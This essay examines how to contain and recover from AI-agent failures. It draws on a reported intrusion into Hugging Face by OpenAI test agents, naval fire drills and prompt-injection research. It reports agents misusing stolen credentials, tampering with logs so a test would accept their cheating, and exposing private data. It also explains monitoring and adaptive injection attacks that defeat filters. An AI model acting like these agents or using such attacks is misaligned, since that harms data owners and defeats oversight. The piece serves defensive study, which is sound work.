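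*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the days it would usually take. Because it ran the model itself, the company also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to anyone outside.

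Hugging Face does not treat this as an argument against safety rules, and weaker rules would help real attackers too. It advises having a capable model ready to run in-house. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that a team should try its tools on real attack material before an incident. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. This is another solution, but a company must arrange access in advance for it to help on the first day.

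The company's fuller timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which investigators sorted into about 6,280 groups. They concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test and a similar one. Forlini reports that most of the actions failed. An employee who worked on the timeline noted that whenever the agent issued a destructive cloud command, it chose the option that only simulates the result. Hugging Face was fortunate in this, because it did not control the agent's choice.

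Much of the recovery was therefore about restoring trust in the systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits mass replacement of credentials, rebuilding from fixed copies of the software, and AI-assisted reconstruction of events. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote it, writes for the training organisation SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered test code that investigators could not tell from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee concludes that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack from evidence that may be partly invented. This seems right for restoring service, though the investigators still needed the reconstruction to establish whose data the agents had reached.

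The intrusion also spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's August plan, the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued when responders were unsure.

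A simple calculation supports pausing on weak evidence. If *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *D* the damage that a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of pausing, then pausing is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* ÷ *D*.

If a pause wastes $20,000 of computing time and a real incident would cost $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.4%. Responders should therefore pause the run even if they think the alert is 99% likely to be false. This holds only if pausing costs that little, so it helps to build agents that can resume where they stopped.

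Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent. The actions that Hugging Face recovered averaged about 160 an hour, or about 80 in half an hour. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining them. The thirty minutes also start only when staff receive the page, which OpenAI aims to send within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting the activity. The PocketOS deletion would have been over before anyone read the alert. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

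The alerts come partly from monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI had such monitors before July but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is an easy test because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident.

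OpenAI also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is building tools to halt tests of a given kind across the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models, and says that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

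It is too early to say how well the 30-minute rule works. Its value will depend on how often staff quickly dismiss a real alert as false, as they might easily have done on 27 June.

### Backups that survive the agent

A backup is useful after an agent failure only if the agent could not also destroy it. Copies that its founder did not know about saved PocketOS. Jarmak points out that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while relying on credentials whose theft would also destroy the means of recovery. Backups are safer if they are kept in a separate account, under a credential that no agent holds, and if the program that makes them can add copies but cannot change or delete old ones. Some storage services also block anyone, even an administrator, from deleting a copy before a set date.

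A company also needs to keep backups long enough to be sure of having one from before a fault. If a fault can go unnoticed for a time *d* and the company makes a backup every *b*, it needs to keep each copy for at least *d* + *b*. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's repository on 26 June, and responders discovered this nine days later, on 5 July. A company that kept daily backups for only a week would have had no copy from before the intrusion.

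Restoring an old copy also erases the good changes made since, so if the shop backs up at midnight and its agent goes wrong at 2 p.m., it loses 14 hours of good orders. With a complete log of changes, the shop can restore the midnight copy and then repeat every change except the faulty agent's. This works only if each log entry records who made the change. Some of the repeated changes may depend on ones the shop left out, such as a customer's order that used a discount the agent set by mistake, and a person may have to settle those cases.

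### Logs an agent cannot rewrite

A program can add entries to an append-only log but cannot alter or remove them. This matters because some agents try to interfere with records. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found agents in the July incident trying to tamper with logs so that the test would accept their cheating.

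The surest protection is to send each entry immediately to a system that the agent cannot reach. A chain of hashes adds a way to detect changes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and any change to the data gives a different one. Each entry's fingerprint includes the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ).

If someone alters entry 50 in a log of 1,000, the fingerprints from 50 to 1,000 no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the owner has to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere else for comparison. The method shows that nobody changed an entry after it was written, but not that the entry was true or that every action was recorded.

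### Actions that can be undone

Designers can make many agent actions reversible for a while. An agent can move files to a recycling area that empties after a week, save an email as a draft, or submit a payment that the bank holds until the evening. The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. If people notice half of the remaining errors each day, a delay of *t* days catches a share of

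1 − (½)ᵗ.

A two-day delay, which Railway's website already applied to deletions, would catch 75%, while a one-hour delay would catch about 3%. A long delay does little harm when the action is deleting old files, but it annoys a customer waiting for a refund, so each type of action needs its own delay.

Repeating an action can also cause damage during recovery. Suppose the agent sends a £40 refund and crashes before recording that it succeeded. Its replacement has no record showing whether to send the money again. Jarmak recommends recording the intended action with a unique number before carrying it out, and using the same number for any retry. A payment service that recognises the number returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the service offers no such check, someone has to compare the records before the work continues.

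Sometimes the best available remedy is a second action that offsets the first. The shop can charge a customer again after a mistaken refund, but the customer may have spent the money or closed the account. Even if the charge succeeds, the customer may lose patience and stop buying from the shop.

Other effects are permanent. Nobody can make a recipient forget an email, and a door that an agent unlocked may already have let someone in. A stolen password becomes useless once its owner replaces it, which is why replacing credentials was such an effective part of Hugging Face's response, but a customer's address or medical history cannot be replaced. In the July incident, one agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset on Hugging Face into a public one. Deleting the public copy would not remove any copies that other people had already downloaded.

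## Rehearsing failures through drills

Revoking an agent's credentials or restoring its data is hard to do well for the first time in an emergency, so teams need to practise. Two fires on American warships, in 1967 and 2020, show who needs to practise and how little drills help when nobody acts on the results.

### Training the whole crew

On 29 July 1967, a rocket fired by accident on the flight deck of the aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal*, off Vietnam. It burst the fuel tank of a parked aircraft, and the fuel caught fire among other aircraft loaded with bombs. The first bomb exploded about a minute and a half later. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal Disaster, 29 July 1967*, that explosion killed or disabled the ship's entire specialist firefighting team.

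Other sailors and marines took over the hoses, many of them with no training in fuel fires. Some sprayed water, which spread the burning fuel and washed away foam that other teams had laid. The Naval Safety Command's *TDNH USS Forrestal Fire 29JUL67* reports 134 dead and 161 injured, and lists insufficient firefighting training among the underlying causes.

By the end of the Second World War, the Navy had trained most of its sailors to fight fires, but by 1967 it was again relying on small expert teams, probably to save money. *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy*, a master's thesis, finds that the Navy carried out most of the damage control recommendations from two investigations of the fire. It attributes this to long-term support from the Navy's most senior officer and broad agreement among other leaders. An officer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute recalls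 that by about 2000, every new sailor had to take a two-day firefighting course before joining a ship's emergency team. The Navy named a firefighting school after a chief who was one of the first to die on the *Forrestal*. In 2021 the school was teaching 300–500 students a week, according to *All Hands*, the Navy's magazine.

Since 1 January 2020, an international rule has required passenger ships to hold a damage-control drill at least every three months. The UK government notes that the rule applies to old ships as well as new ones. Crews have to vary the scenario and act as if the emergency were real, including closing watertight doors and operating pumps. Only people with damage-control duties have to take part.

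Frequent practice makes sense because people forget skills they don't use. In a 1998 review of experiments, Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day of training but a large one after a year without practice. By then the average person performed worse than about 92% of people had just after training. A yearly drill is therefore probably too rare, but the review doesn't show that three months is the right interval.

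### The *Bonhomme Richard*

The USS *Bonhomme Richard*, an amphibious assault ship, had spent 19 months under repair in San Diego when a fire started in a vehicle storage space on 12 July 2020. The fire burned for more than four days, spread to 11 of the ship's 14 levels and did over $3 billion in damage, and the Navy decommissioned the ship. The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021) attributed the fire to arson, but the loss of the ship to the failure to put the fire out.

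Firehouse's *Navy Cites 'Repeated Failures' in Warship Blaze* describes a late fire alarm on a warship. A sailor walking past a space saw that it looked foggy, but smelled no smoke and carried on. More than ten minutes later, another sailor reported smoke to the officer of the deck, who held off raising the alarm because the smoke might have had a harmless cause. At least ten more minutes passed before the alarm sounded. The crew had in effect practised this delay, because its training stressed seeing a fire before announcing it.

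About 87% of the ship's fire stations were officially inactive, meaning the crew had stopped doing routine maintenance on them. Inactive stations were not necessarily broken, but the ones nearest the fire were useless. On the deck above the fire, one station had no hoses. At another, one hose was connected to equipment over the ship's side and someone had cut the other. The sailors who went to find a hose came back without one.

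The ship also had a foam sprinkler system, which the crew never used. A button on the deck above the fire might have started it, and sailors could have reached that button until at least 10 a.m. None of the crew members investigators interviewed had thought to press it. The button may not have worked, because sailors had signed off maintenance checks without properly doing them. The foam would have covered only the port side of the space, and the fire began on the starboard side, though investigators thought the foam could still have slowed it. At 9:44 someone cut the electricity that ran the pumps, probably because the duty officer wrongly believed the fire was electrical.

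Civilian firefighters arrived at about 8:30, but the crew gave them little information or direction. City and federal teams had incompatible radios. Everyone had left the ship by 10:50, when a large explosion threw debris across the pier.

### Failed drills without correction

The crew had held many drills, and the Navy's standard was to start fighting the fire within 12 minutes.

| Date | Drill | Result |
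|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Outside evaluation | Failed with 69%; the pass mark was 80% |
| 23 January 2019 | Practice for a required drill | More than 36 minutes before anyone fought the simulated fire |
| 31 January 2019 | First required drill of the repair period | Passed, although the crew took 14 minutes |
| 23 July 2019 | Second required drill | Passed with 96%, although the crew took 16 minutes, or 23 by the drill's own timeline |
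| December 2019 to February 2020 | The crew's own drills | 11 failures in a row |
| April and June 2020 | The crew's own drills | Six passes, with 80–90% |
| Due November 2019 | Third required drill | Postponed twice and never held |

According to the investigation's summary, the crew missed the time standard on 14 consecutive occasions before the fire, a figure often repeated in press reports. This is hard to reconcile with the detailed findings, which include score sheets from June 2020 on which the crew received full marks for starting within 12 minutes. Those marks deserve little trust, however, because sailors described walking through a drill beforehand in the exact place where it would be held, and several had not put on firefighting clothing or breathing apparatus for more than a year.

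The 11 failures are well documented, but nobody scheduled extra training after them. The captain and his deputy told investigators they did not know about the failures. The ship's eight emergency teams together needed at least 48 drills a year. The ship recorded 37, of which 16 were failures. The Navy's tracking system understated the shortfall because it listed only three teams. A 2018 report on a fire aboard another ship had described the same weakness.

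The drills were also too similar. In the last year, every plan for the crew's own drills put the fire in one of three sleeping areas. The crew never practised with foam and rarely practised with outside firefighters. Many sailors had never learned to disconnect the temporary cables and hoses that ran through the hatches, so they could not close off the fire. Lines through open hatches had also hampered the crew of the *Helge Ingstad*.

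The ship's fire safety council postponed the third required drill in February 2020, partly because the crew had scored well in the first two. But the evaluators had not graded the crew against the fleet's own fire exercise, so the crew passed even though it was too slow.

The Navy charged a 21-year-old sailor with arson, but a court-martial acquitted him on 30 September 2022 (Los Angeles Times, *Sailor acquitted of arson in San Diego Navy ship fire*, 2022). His lawyers had argued that a faulty vehicle or lithium-ion batteries might have started the fire. The official finding has not changed. In *Navy Ship Maintenance* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, still attributes the fire to arson by a crew member. The cause is therefore less certain than the official finding suggests, but the crew's poor preparation would have mattered just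 as much in an accidental fire.

The Navy then reviewed 15 major fires from the previous 12 years. The U.S. Navy's *Navy releases extensive Bonhomme Richard fire report, Major Fires Review* (2021) says ineffective learning was one of the main reasons fires kept happening. The Navy had introduced the required drills after an earlier fire led it to scrap the submarine *Miami*. Eleven of the 15 fires broke out outside normal working hours, according to GAO's *Navy Ship Fires* (2023), so a drill on a weekday morning would not have tested the people on duty during most of them.

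Inspectors now visit ships without notice. On the first 17, they found people who did not know they were on an emergency team. The Navy has had no major fire on a ship under repair since 2020, after 13 in about 12 years. If fires had continued at the old rate, the chance of none in more than five years would be well under 1%, so the improvement is probably real. But the Navy also changed its staffing, storage and inspections, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from drills. In 2023, GAO found that the Navy had no service-wide measure of whether its fire training worked.

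### Causing software failures on purpose

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a running system to check that it keeps working. Netflix popularised it from about 2010 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) describes the method. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos start each second, and predict that a fault will not change it. They then cause the fault for a small share of users, compare them with a similar group without the fault, and stop if the measure diverges between the two groups.

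An agent team could use this method to test for the mistake at PocketOS, where an agent met a credential problem and used a token it found elsewhere. The team would withdraw the agent's credential in the middle of a task and leave a decoy in a nearby file. The decoy would open nothing but would raise an alarm if anyone used it. If the agent ignores the decoy in all of *n* independent runs, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate of misuse in that situation is below

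3 ÷ *n*.

An agent that completes a hundred test runs without misusing a credential could still have a misuse rate of nearly 3%. If it meets the same kind of problem 1,000 times a month, it could misuse a credential about 30 times, so it still needs narrow permissions.

Google has run company-wide disaster tests (DiRT) since 2006. Krishnan explains in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) that the tests cover people and procedures as well as machines. In one scenario, an earthquake cuts off the company's headquarters, and other offices have to manage without the staff there. Another test put a data centre on its backup generators. Staff discovered that they did not know how to get emergency approval to buy more fuel, a problem that testing the generators alone would not have exposed.

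A tabletop exercise is much cheaper. A facilitator describes an incident one development at a time, and the people who would handle it discuss how they would respond. The exercise cannot damage the system, but participants may describe a recovery that would fail in practice.

### Evidence that practice helps

We can expect fault injection to work because it runs error-handling code, which companies seldom exercise in normal operation. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan and colleagues examined 198 failures in five widely used data systems. They traced 92% of the catastrophic failures to software that mishandled an error it had already detected, and judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught 58% of those failures.

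Most of the direct evidence that drills help comes from companies' own accounts. Netflix had practised moving its traffic out of an entire Amazon cloud region before part of Amazon's service failed in September 2015, and it reported only a brief disruption. The practice may have helped, but Netflix had also spent years designing its software to survive such failures.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* is a popular source on incident-response exercises. Breaches cost an average of $3.26 million at companies that had a response team and tested their plan, compared with $5.92 million at companies that did neither. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of testing a plan from that of having a team, and companies that do both probably have better security in other ways. Reviews of health-emergency exercises are also limited as evidence, because most of the underlying studies ask participants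 whether they feel better prepared and do not measure how they later respond.

There is even less evidence on drills for AI agents. No published study seems to compare teams that have practised handling an agent failure with teams that have not. The case for agent drills therefore rests on evidence from other fields and on the faults that each drill exposes.

### A drill for a support agent

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a tabletop exercise from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, describes a fictional 35-person company that sells booking software to hotels. Its support agent, Harbor, answers customers' requests and makes small changes, such as correcting a guest's name. Harbor's credential lets it change any hotel's records. Company policy requires such credentials to expire after 90 days, but nobody added this one to the list.

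At 8:15 on a Wednesday, a hotel complains that check-out dates on six bookings changed overnight. The changes are logged under Harbor's name, although the hotel has not asked for help in three weeks.

Six people take part: the head of engineering, Harbor's engineer, another engineer, the support lead, the head of product and the chief executive. They should start by choosing someone to lead, someone to record each decision and its time, and someone who isn't fixing the problem to talk to hotels. The facilitator could then announce that Harbor's engineer is on a flight. The others would have to find the logs and the off switch themselves, as untrained sailors had to take over the hoses on the *Forrestal*.

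At 8:25 the team learns that Harbor made 214 changes at 19 hotels between 2:40 and 3:55 a.m. All of them came from one request by a twentieth customer, who asked to extend a booking and mentioned other properties in the same group. Harbor is still running. Stopping it would delay some routine replies, but leaving it on could spoil more bookings, so the team should stop it at once. Many companies will find it harder to decide who may give that order, and who may give it if that person is asleep.

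The team then hears several explanations:

- At 8:35, it suspects that the wording of the request misled Harbor. It also finds a programming flaw: a command that does not name a customer applies to all of them.
- At 9:00, an engineer points out that the company supplying Harbor's model updated it the evening before. Harbor's engineer begins writing to customers about a supplier's change.
- At 9:15, a separate log shows that someone used Harbor's credential at 1:10 a.m. from an outside address and exported guest records from every hotel.

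The flaw is real and the model update did happen, but neither explains an export that came before the customer's request. The team should not send the letter about the supplier. It should tell the hotels, starting with those expecting guests that day, which bookings changed and that it is still investigating the cause.

At 9:30 the team goes to revoke the credential and finds a second one with the same name. Someone created it 11 days earlier through the account of a contractor who left in the spring. Synergetic Solutions warns that revoking a credential stops investigators from watching for its next use. That is a weak reason to wait when the intruder has already taken every hotel's guest records. The team should save the logs and the details of both credentials, revoke both and disable the contractor's account. It should then try both credentials to confirm that the system refuses them.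 Suppose it finishes at 9:45.

The published exercise ends before anyone restores data, so the figures from here on are invented. Suppose each change affected a different booking and the log kept the old values. A program can restore the 180 bookings that nobody has edited since. Hotel staff have edited the other 34, and restoring those automatically could overwrite a correct change. The team phones the hotels and settles 26 of the 34 bookings by evening.

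| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first misuse (1:10) to the first report (8:15) | 7 hours 5 minutes |
| Time to revoke | From the first report to the refusal of both credentials (9:45) | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Records changed | Bookings that Harbor wrongly altered | 214 |
| Share recovered | Correctly restored bookings ÷ wrongly altered bookings | 206 ÷ 214, or 96% |

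The last figure covers only altered bookings. The company cannot recover the exported guest records, so it should count those separately.

The measures also show where an improvement would help most. Harbor made its last wrong change more than four hours before the hotel complained, so faster revocation that morning would not have saved a single booking. While an agent is still making changes at a rate *r*, the number of wrong changes is about

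*N* = *r* × (*time to detect* + *time to stop*).

Harbor made about 2.9 changes a minute. If an alarm had sounded after ten minutes and someone had stopped Harbor 15 minutes later, it would have altered about 71 bookings. A rule limiting each request to one customer's records would have blocked all 214 changes, but not the export.

Every weakness identified in the review needs a named person to fix it and a deadline. The team should then repeat the drill with different details until it passes. Otherwise, like the crew of the *Bonhomme Richard*, it will have an accurate record of its failures but be no better prepared for a real emergency.

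### Discussions and live tests

In a tabletop exercise, the script sets how long most steps take. The team can measure how long it takes to decide to revoke a credential, but it needs a test with real credentials to find out how long the revocation takes and whether the old credential stops working.

The company can start more safely with a copy of the booking system that contains invented hotels. At a time the responders do not know in advance, a program makes wrong changes using a credential that works only in the copy. The responders have to notice the changes, revoke the credential and restore the data. Once they can do this reliably, the company can revoke Harbor's production credential at a quiet hour, with a replacement ready.

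Live tests can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one of a hundred databases. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers cancelled the test, but their plan for undoing the change failed, and restoring access took about an hour. In 2001, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported that lifeboat accidents had killed 12 seafarers in ten years, all during training or testing.

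Revoking a real credential is risky because another program may depend on it without anyone knowing. Staff who expect a drill may dismiss a real attack. Before a live test, the company therefore needs a tested way to undo it, a limit at which the test will stop, and someone with the authority to stop it. Afterwards, the company must remove every test credential, or it may leave the same weakness as in the Harbor exercise.

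Public bodies have also begun to practise for AI incidents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held tabletop exercises with government and industry specialists in June and September 2024. It used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and governments should share information about attacks on AI systems. The exercises were discussions, so they could not show whether anyone could revoke an agent's access in time.

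Since January 2025, European Union law has required large financial firms selected by regulators to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, normally at least every three years. The rule is not specific to AI, but a test could include an agent that supports one of a bank's critical services.

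## Where the comparison with ships fails

A simulated attack tests something that a merchant ship's flooding drill does not, which is how the defences hold up against someone who has studied them. The case for treating agents like ships rests on four premises:

1. Damage is random, so records of past accidents show where it is likely to occur.
2. It spreads according to known physical laws.
3. The walls stay as the builders left them.
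4. The crew is separate from the hazard it fights.

When these assumptions hold, a designer can calculate how well a set of compartments will work, and a crew can rely on the compartments that are still dry. The assumptions were only roughly true at sea, where crews left doors open and owners cut costs. With AI agents, an attacker may choose where the damage occurs, or the agents acting as crew may cause it themselves.

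### An attacker who picks the compartment

The attained subdivision index *A*, which was 0.871 for the invented company with four compartments, weights each failure by how often it happens. An attacker who can break into any one compartment would ignore those weights and choose payments, where the company survives only 60% of failures. If the attacker can reach everything, the company's chance of surviving is 10%.

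Suppose the company can make only one of two improvements. It can make mail, code and staging perfectly safe, or it can cap transfers, which raises survival for payments to 0.90.

| Design | Average (*A*) | Worst single compartment | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.871 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mail, code and staging perfected | 0.902 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Transfers capped | 0.901 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

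If an attacker targets payments, the cap cuts the chance of ruin from 40% to 10%, while perfecting three compartments doesn't help, even though it looks very slightly better than the cap on average. Neither improvement helps once a failure reaches every compartment, so the barriers between compartments also matter more than their 2% weight in the average suggests.

Most companies face accidents as well as attacks. If a share *f* of failures comes from someone who can choose the compartment, the chance of survival is

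(1 − *f*) × *A* + *f* × *s*(worst).

With *f* = 0.2, the original design scores 0.817, the three perfected compartments score 0.842 and the cap scores 0.901. The cap is clearly the best of the three, even though four out of five failures are still accidents.

The worst-case figure can overstate the damage, because an attacker may want customer data from the mail system and have no interest in ruining the company. It can also understate the damage if a team estimates *s* by practising recovery from ordinary mistakes, because a thief with the same credential would do more harm. A confused agent might refund the wrong 20 customers, while a thief would send the largest permitted sums to accounts they could empty that night. It is safer to ask how much the credential could move in a day, which the company can answer without any probabilities.

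### The dispute over averaged risk

Risk analysts argued about the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security set priorities with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm it would do. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that this can misdirect money. One reason is that the formula leaves out correlations between the three factors, which can reverse the ranking of two risks.

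Ezell and colleagues defended the general approach in 2010, seeing no fundamental difference between conditional probabilities for terrorism and those for natural hazards or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the defender's own estimate. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the defender's ranking is wrong because the attacker anticipated it.

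In their main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. B gives the attacker a better chance of success, so a standard analysis favors putting all the protection there. This is right if the attacker knows no more than the defender, because heavy protection against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for light protection against both.

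Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will switch to A if it would not. The expected number of lives saved is:

- heavy protection against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- light protection against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Spreading the protection is now better, although only what the attacker can learn has changed. Someone attacking a commercial agent can often learn this cheaply, by buying a subscription and experimenting on their own copy.

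Past attack records can mislead too. Brown and Cox give invented figures for two kinds of attack, A and B:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups, and A looks dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers preferred it. A defender who saw only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If this pushed everyone towards B, the success rate within each group would roughly double. A company could make the same mistake with its log of attacks on its agents, because the log shows how often each attack worked but seldom how skilled the attacker was.

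Ezell and Collins objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would scale up. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They were right on both points, but the complaint about scale was still fair, because showing that a formula can fail does not show that its replacement will work on thousands of real targets. A later review of more than 60 articles and reports by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found that the field still defines terrorism risk by the formula's basic terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

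Cox's preferred alternative, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes, is a two-level model. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. If *s*(*a*, *d*) is the chance of surviving attack *a* with defence *d*, and the attacker wants to ruin the defender, the defender looks for

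max over *d* of [min over *a* of *s*(*a*, *d*)].

Anyone can do this on paper for four compartments and two possible improvements, and the answer is the transfer cap. The method requires a list of the attacks but not their probabilities, and an attacker may find an attack that is not on the list. Muruaga's list of forbidden pairs had the same weakness.

### Repeated attempts

Surviving one collision does not tempt the other ship to come back and try a different angle. A failed prompt injection usually costs the attacker very little, so they can try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

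1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Anthropic reported a single-attempt rate of 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. At that rate, the formula gives 9.5% for 100 attempts, well above the reported 5–6%. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%.

Differences between targets could also explain it. Suppose attacks never succeed in 92.5% of the test scenarios, and each attempt in the other 7.5% has a 1.33% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts succeed in only about 5.5% of scenarios, because most of the retries go to scenarios where no attack can work. Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure should do better on later attempts. The reported figures show only the combined result of the two effects.

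Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, show the effect of uneven targets much more clearly. The middle column comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

Rounding cannot explain the last row. In over a third of the cases, all 100 attempts failed, so the simple formula is too pessimistic over long runs. But a buyer who saw only the 4.7% figure would have badly underestimated what a patient attacker could do.

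A team also cannot assume that a model's score in one setting applies in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, it was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models are generally harder to hijack, though progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls the model the company's most robust so far on an outside injection benchmark. But Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found in the documentation for the earlier Mythos 5 that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections. It noted similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

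Better resistance also helps less than it seems to when attackers can easily make many attempts. If a new model reduced the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 0.01%, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have the same 9.5% chance of success as one making 100 attempts against the old model. A limit on what the agent can reach caps the damage from a success, however many attempts came before it. The limit has to cover the total across sessions, because a thief who can steal at most £500 per session can still take £50,000 over 100 sessions.

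### Attacks designed after the defence

Many tests of prompt injection use a fixed set of attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) contrasts these fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change the injected text according to how the model responds. The attacker may also know the defence in advance. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows what information the defence uses, its instructions and how it reaches decisions, but cannot see the model's internal numbers.

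A defence that does very well against fixed attacks can do poorly against adaptive ones. The best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which used several kinds of automated search and human testers to get past 12 defences. Some of these guarded against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Another group, which the web-agent benchmark also cites, got past all eight injection defences it tested.

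*AutoDojo* (2026) tests an attack that takes much less effort, in which a language model rewrites injections using only a small number of queries. PIGuard, a filter and one of the ten defences tested, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. Some other defences kept working, particularly those that restrict the whole system and do not depend on recognising malicious text. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the increase from zero matters more than the exact rate.

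*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide. An automated attacker revised its methods over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user received it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured this kind of check, because a program can look for a known secret far more easily than it can recognise an undeserved refund.

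Test results for a real product can also mislead in this way. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts against Claude Code's auto mode would normally put the true success rate below about 0.4%, if the attempts were independent. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an attack designed for the product by the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time, though on a small sample. The results are compatible because the 0.4% applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and Rehberger's was different.

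Adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger because researchers often give the attacker detailed feedback, such as the defence's explanation of why it blocked something. A criminal who sends a malicious email may see no response, and every failed attempt gives the target a chance to notice the attack. A filter that a determined expert can beat may still stop most of the crude attacks a company receives, so it is worth having. But a test in which no attacks got past the filter is not a reason to give an agent more access.

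### Fast and invisible failures

An officer can estimate how fast water will enter a hull from the size and depth of the hole, but no comparable formula exists for how a harmful instruction spreads, because that depends on how each agent interprets it. The same instruction can do nothing in one agent and wipe a database in another. Matsuoka points out that a hidden instruction can stay inactive until it is triggered by a combination of ordinary topics, a certain date or a particular set of tools. Nobody can test every combination, and a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently once it has tools.

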